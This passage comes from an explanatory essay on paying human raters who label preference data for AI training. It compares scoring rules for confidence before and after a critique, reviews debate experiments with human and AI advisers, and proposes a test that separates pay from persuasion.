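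Infinitely many rules work if the developer allows enough slack. Shah and Zhou narrow them down with another "no free lunch" condition, which requires that a rater who answers arbitrarily and then copies the reference be paid nothing. Exactly one rule meets this condition with the smallest possible slack. According to the reviews published by ICML, a stricter version of the condition makes an honest rule impossible again.

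The rule gives no guarantee for raters within the slack. Shah and Zhou acknowledge that such a rater may have an incentive to choose one answer or the other, and that no rule can control which. This matters more for preference labels than for factual questions, because raters' confidence is often close to 50% on pairs of similar quality. In *Aligning to Illusions*, wrong labels on such pairs did the most damage to reward models.

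A developer who knows the answers to the gold questions might show them to raters as the references. Shah and Zhou argue that their theory still holds in this case, because raters can't tell which questions are gold. But if raters learned that the reference is always right on the questions that determine their pay, they would do best to copy it every time. A developer using critiques should therefore include some wrong critiques on gold questions.

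### A rule tested only in simulation

Shah and Zhou's evidence that a second look improves labels comes from simulations. They gave simulated workers one error rate for first answers and a lower one for final answers, then trained classifiers on the resulting labels. Five workers with a second look produced better results than nine without one.

One ICML reviewer objected that the payment rule played no part in these simulations. Shah and Zhou had assumed that a second look reduces errors and then measured how much this helps. They answered that they didn't know the real error rates, so they had tried a wide range. Their case that the rule would reduce errors rests on the proof and on earlier evidence that reminders help people notice their own mistakes.

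Later tests with real workers used other payment rules. Kobayashi and colleagues paid a fixed fee. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Millionaire*, considered the two-stage set-up impractical on Amazon Mechanical Turk because it needs a reference for every question. They instead let workers ask for a hint before answering. A wrong answer to a gold question reduces the bonus to zero, and a correct answer given after a hint multiplies it by a number below 1, about 0.62 with their threshold of 75%.

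The price of a hint may be too high. A worker who has no idea keeps half of her bonus on average by guessing. If she takes the hint, she keeps only 62% of the bonus when she is right, so the hint is worthwhile only if it makes her at least 81% sure. A worker who is already more than 62% sure should refuse any hint, even one that reveals the answer. Yet under Han and colleagues' theory, workers should ask for help whenever they are less than 69% sure.

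Their experiment still produced good labels. Workers completed 99% of the questions about pictures of bridges, compared with 74% when they could skip questions, and majority votes contained fewer errors. But the comparison groups had no hints, so the hints alone could explain the improvement.

A worker's use of hints also helped determine how much weight to give her votes. When Han and colleagues gave more weight to workers who used few hints, the error rate of ten-worker votes fell from 16.7% to 11.7% on the bridges and from 4.5% to 4.0% on dog breeds. They chose the weights by hand, so another task might need different ones. But a hint can't replace the two-step protocol, because the worker never records what she thought before seeing it.

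### Scoring the final report, both reports or the improvement

Shah and Zhou's impossibility result arises because the developer pays less for switching. A developer who drops that penalty can ask the rater for one probability before the critique and another after it, and use a proper scoring rule to set the payment for each.

Suppose the fact in dispute can be checked, and the quadratic rule pays up to a dollar per report. A rater is 70% sure of A and expects to remain 70% sure after the critique. Her final report will earn 79 cents on average, whatever she says first. The table shows her average earnings under three payment rules:

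| First report for A | Final report only | Both reports | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79¢ | 109¢ | 49¢ |
| 50% | 79¢ | 154¢ | 4¢ |
| 70% (honest) | 79¢ | 158¢ | 0¢ |
| 100% | 79¢ | 149¢ | 9¢ |

Paying a rater only for her final report gives her no reason to lie in her first report, but also no reason to work on it. She can enter 50%, wait for the critique, and start thinking then. The developer would record a large revision even though she had formed no opinion before the critique.

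Paying for improvement is much worse. The payment is the final report's score minus the first report's score, which rewards her for making the first report as bad as possible. Her best strategy is to claim she is certain of B, the answer she thinks is probably wrong, and then pretend the critique persuaded her that A is better. This earns her 49 cents on average from a critique that taught her nothing, or 64 cents if the developer doesn't deduct money when the score falls.

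The same problem arises with plain labels. If a rater earns a bonus for correcting a wrong label, her best strategy is to first pick the response she thinks is worse, then switch after the critique. A dataset collected this way would make critiques look extremely persuasive.

A rater can be paid for the sum of the scores on her reports before and after the critique. This sum equals twice the first score plus the improvement, so she earns more if the critique helps her. She would lose more than she gained by starting with a deliberately bad report, because the first score counts twice and the improvement only once.

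Scoring the first report also gives raters a stronger reason to form their own view. Suppose a rater can read carefully and be right 70% of the time, or skip the reading and rely on a reference that is right 80% of the time. If her errors are unrelated to the reference's, combining the two views raises her final report's average score from 84 cents to about 86. Careful reading therefore earns her less than 2 cents if only the final report is paid, but almost 6 cents if the first report is paid too.

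Neither rule pays a rater much for considering a critique carefully. Suppose the rater who is 70% confident expects that a careful look at the critique will leave her at either 90% or 50%, with equal chances. Taking that look raises her average payment for the final report by 4 cents. To cover the 50 cents that two unpaid minutes cost her, the maximum payment for the final report would have to be $12.50.

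### A price for each extra round

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, built the cost of listening into the score. In their experiment, a judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story without reading the story. Two human debaters who had read it each argued for one answer and could reveal short quotations. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to stop or hear more. The score was

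log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

Before the deduction, a judge who is certain and right scores 0, and one who says 50% scores −1. Scores are in bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Another round is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to raise the score before the deduction by more than 0.05 bits.

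Suppose a judge is 70% sure. If she expects the next round to leave her at 80% or 60%, with equal chances, the expected gain is 0.035 bits, which is less than the deduction for another round, so she should stop. If she expects 85% or 55% instead, the gain is 0.080 bits, which exceeds the deduction, so she should continue. Once she is more than about 99.4% sure, even a round that revealed the answer would not be worth the deduction.

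Michael and colleagues paid the judges by the hour regardless of their scores, and used average scores only to rank them on a leaderboard. The 19 participants, who took turns as judges and debaters, included 12 members of New York University's debate team and 6 members of the research team. They may have cared about the ranking or the research more than a typical rater would.

Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of debates. They did so in 74% of comparison sessions, where one adviser argued for an answer that was right half the time. In 33% of the mistakes, judges had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could respond to their final reasoning.

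Overconfidence is a more likely cause of these early stops than the deduction for extra rounds. A judge who gives 95% to the wrong answer loses 4.3 bits, as much as the deduction for 86 extra rounds, so a judge who understood the score would stop early only if she were almost certain. Michael and colleagues found that judges were fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident when they reported high confidence. The leaderboard may have contributed, since rankings can reward exaggeration, but the experiment had no group without a leaderboard to test this.

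If a rater changes her label after a critique, the developer could show her a reply to the critique as a precaution before she submits her final answer. Raters who keep their labels would also need to see a reply, or changing a label would take more work than keeping it.

The score also covered only the judge's last probability. Debaters could see the earlier ones, so a judge could have understated her confidence to draw out a better argument. A developer who wants to measure revision has to score the first report too.

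### Confidence before and after a debate

Two newer studies recorded judges' confidence before and after they heard from AI advisers. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people on Prolific, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and in others one copy argued a randomly chosen side.

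Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing a single adviser. Their final Brier score, the average squared error of their stated confidence, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser. Lower is better, so judges who heard one adviser would have done better by always reporting 50%, which scores 0.25.

Part of that error may come from the study's confidence scale, which ran from 0 to 100. People choosing between two answers should think the one they pick has at least a 50% chance of being right. But people in the "low" group reported 40 or less, apparently to mean "not very sure", and a Brier score treats those reports as a belief that they were probably wrong.

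The single-adviser sessions show how judges responded to good and bad advice:

| Adviser's position | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with judge | Right | 135 | 10.4% |
| Agreed with judge | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |
| Disagreed with judge | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| Disagreed with judge | Right | 140 | 50.7% |

Judges were more likely to switch when the adviser was right, so they didn't just follow every adviser. Yet half of the judges who started with a correct answer abandoned it when the adviser argued against it. More judges started out right than wrong, so advisers who disagreed caused about 71 changes for the worse and 62 for the better.

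With a single adviser, judges who were right at first were more likely to end up wrong if their initial confidence was low (40.7%) than if it was strong (26.7%). Debate reduced these figures to 11.8% and 13.1%, respectively. A developer who collects graded first labels could use them to choose which revisions to double-check.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, and rated their confidence. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy that argued for one statement. Everyone then chose and rated their confidence again.

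Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate about the same statements. Among those with a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the low starting point makes it hard to interpret. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of the participants to hold a false belief about the topic. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin after the debate, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3% to about 50%, more than half of the observed gain. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people read these debates and 80 had a single adviser. With groups of that size, the difference in final accuracy between the two groups could also be due to chance.

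Answers given with high confidence after the debate were right more often, though. Among participants who read debates about the statements they judged, including some who then discussed them in groups, 61.3% of answers after the debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75. People who started with low confidence improved by about 4 points more than the others, but this difference was not statistically significant.

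Neither study compared ways of paying judges. Both recruited on Prolific, but Rahman and colleagues leave the pay terms to an appendix, and Carro and colleagues give none in their main text. The results therefore show that the format of the advice can change how people revise, but not whether judges who followed bad advice believed it or just wanted to finish.

### Separating pay from persuasion

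To answer that question, a developer would have to vary the pay and the quality of the critique independently. Three payment schemes would cover the main possibilities:

- a fixed fee per task, with no pay for the time spent on the critique
- the same fee, plus a fixed payment for that time
- both of these, plus a quadratic score for each of the two reports.

Each scheme adds one thing to the previous one, so a difference in results between the two can be attributed to that addition. The developer would assign each rater to one scheme for the whole experiment, because people judge a bonus against the last one they received. The developer would also promise raters that their answers won't affect their future work.

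Within each scheme, raters would see three kinds of critique in random order. A sound critique points out a real weakness in the response the rater chose, such as a wrong date in a history of the Suez Canal. A flawed critique alleges a weakness that isn't there. An empty critique asks the rater to think again without giving a reason. All three should challenge the rater's choice and be about the same length.

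Keeping a label has to take the same amount of work as changing it. After the critique, the form would show both responses again with nothing selected, and every rater would enter a new probability and write one sentence explaining it. The form would not display the first label, since people may defend whatever label is shown as their own.

The developer also needs to know how far each critique should move a rater. It could estimate this with a separate group of experts who have unlimited paid time and check every claim. Suppose a sound critique lowers these experts' confidence in A from 70% to 44%. This divides the odds on A by about three, from 7:3 to 7:9. By Bayes' rule, the same critique should move a rater who starts at 95% only to about 86%. Her fall of 9 points and a fall of 26 points from a colleague who started at 70% could therefore be equally good responses.

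These invented results show how a developer could read the experiment. All the raters start at 70%, and the entries are their average confidence after the critique:

| Critique | Warranted | Fee only | Fee and paid time | Paid time and scored reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 44% | 62% | 52% | 46% |
| Flawed | 70% | 62% | 66% | 69% |
| Empty | 70% | 68% | 69% | 70% |

Raters on the basic fee respond identically to sound and flawed critiques, so they can't be checking the claims. Their confidence stays 18 points too high after sound critiques, which would look like stubbornness, and falls 8 points too far after flawed ones, which would look like compliance. Paying for their time creates a 14-point gap in confidence between the two kinds of critique, and scoring their reports widens it to 23 points. If the results were the same under all three payment schemes, pay would not explain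 the errors, and the developer should examine how convincing the flawed critiques are.

Such a test need not be large. If individual reports have a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting an 8-point change in the gap between sound and flawed critiques would take about 300 independent labels for each of the nine combinations, or roughly 2,700 in total. Labels from the same rater are not independent, so the test would need more than this.

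Raters may also change during the experiment. In Kobayashi and colleagues' bird experiment, workers who saw good reference answers did better on a later test without reference answers, while the others showed no clear improvement. Raters could likewise learn from sound critiques, or learn to ignore critiques after a run of flawed ones. Every payment group should therefore see the same mix of sound and flawed critiques, and the developer should check whether results differ between early and late tasks.

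Questions of taste need a simpler version, because nobody can score a probability that plain condolences are better than long ones. For such pairs, the developer would have to drop the third payment scheme or ask raters to predict what share of people will prefer each reply. The developer can still compare paid and unpaid time and use empty critiques, which give a rater no new reason to change her mind on any subject.
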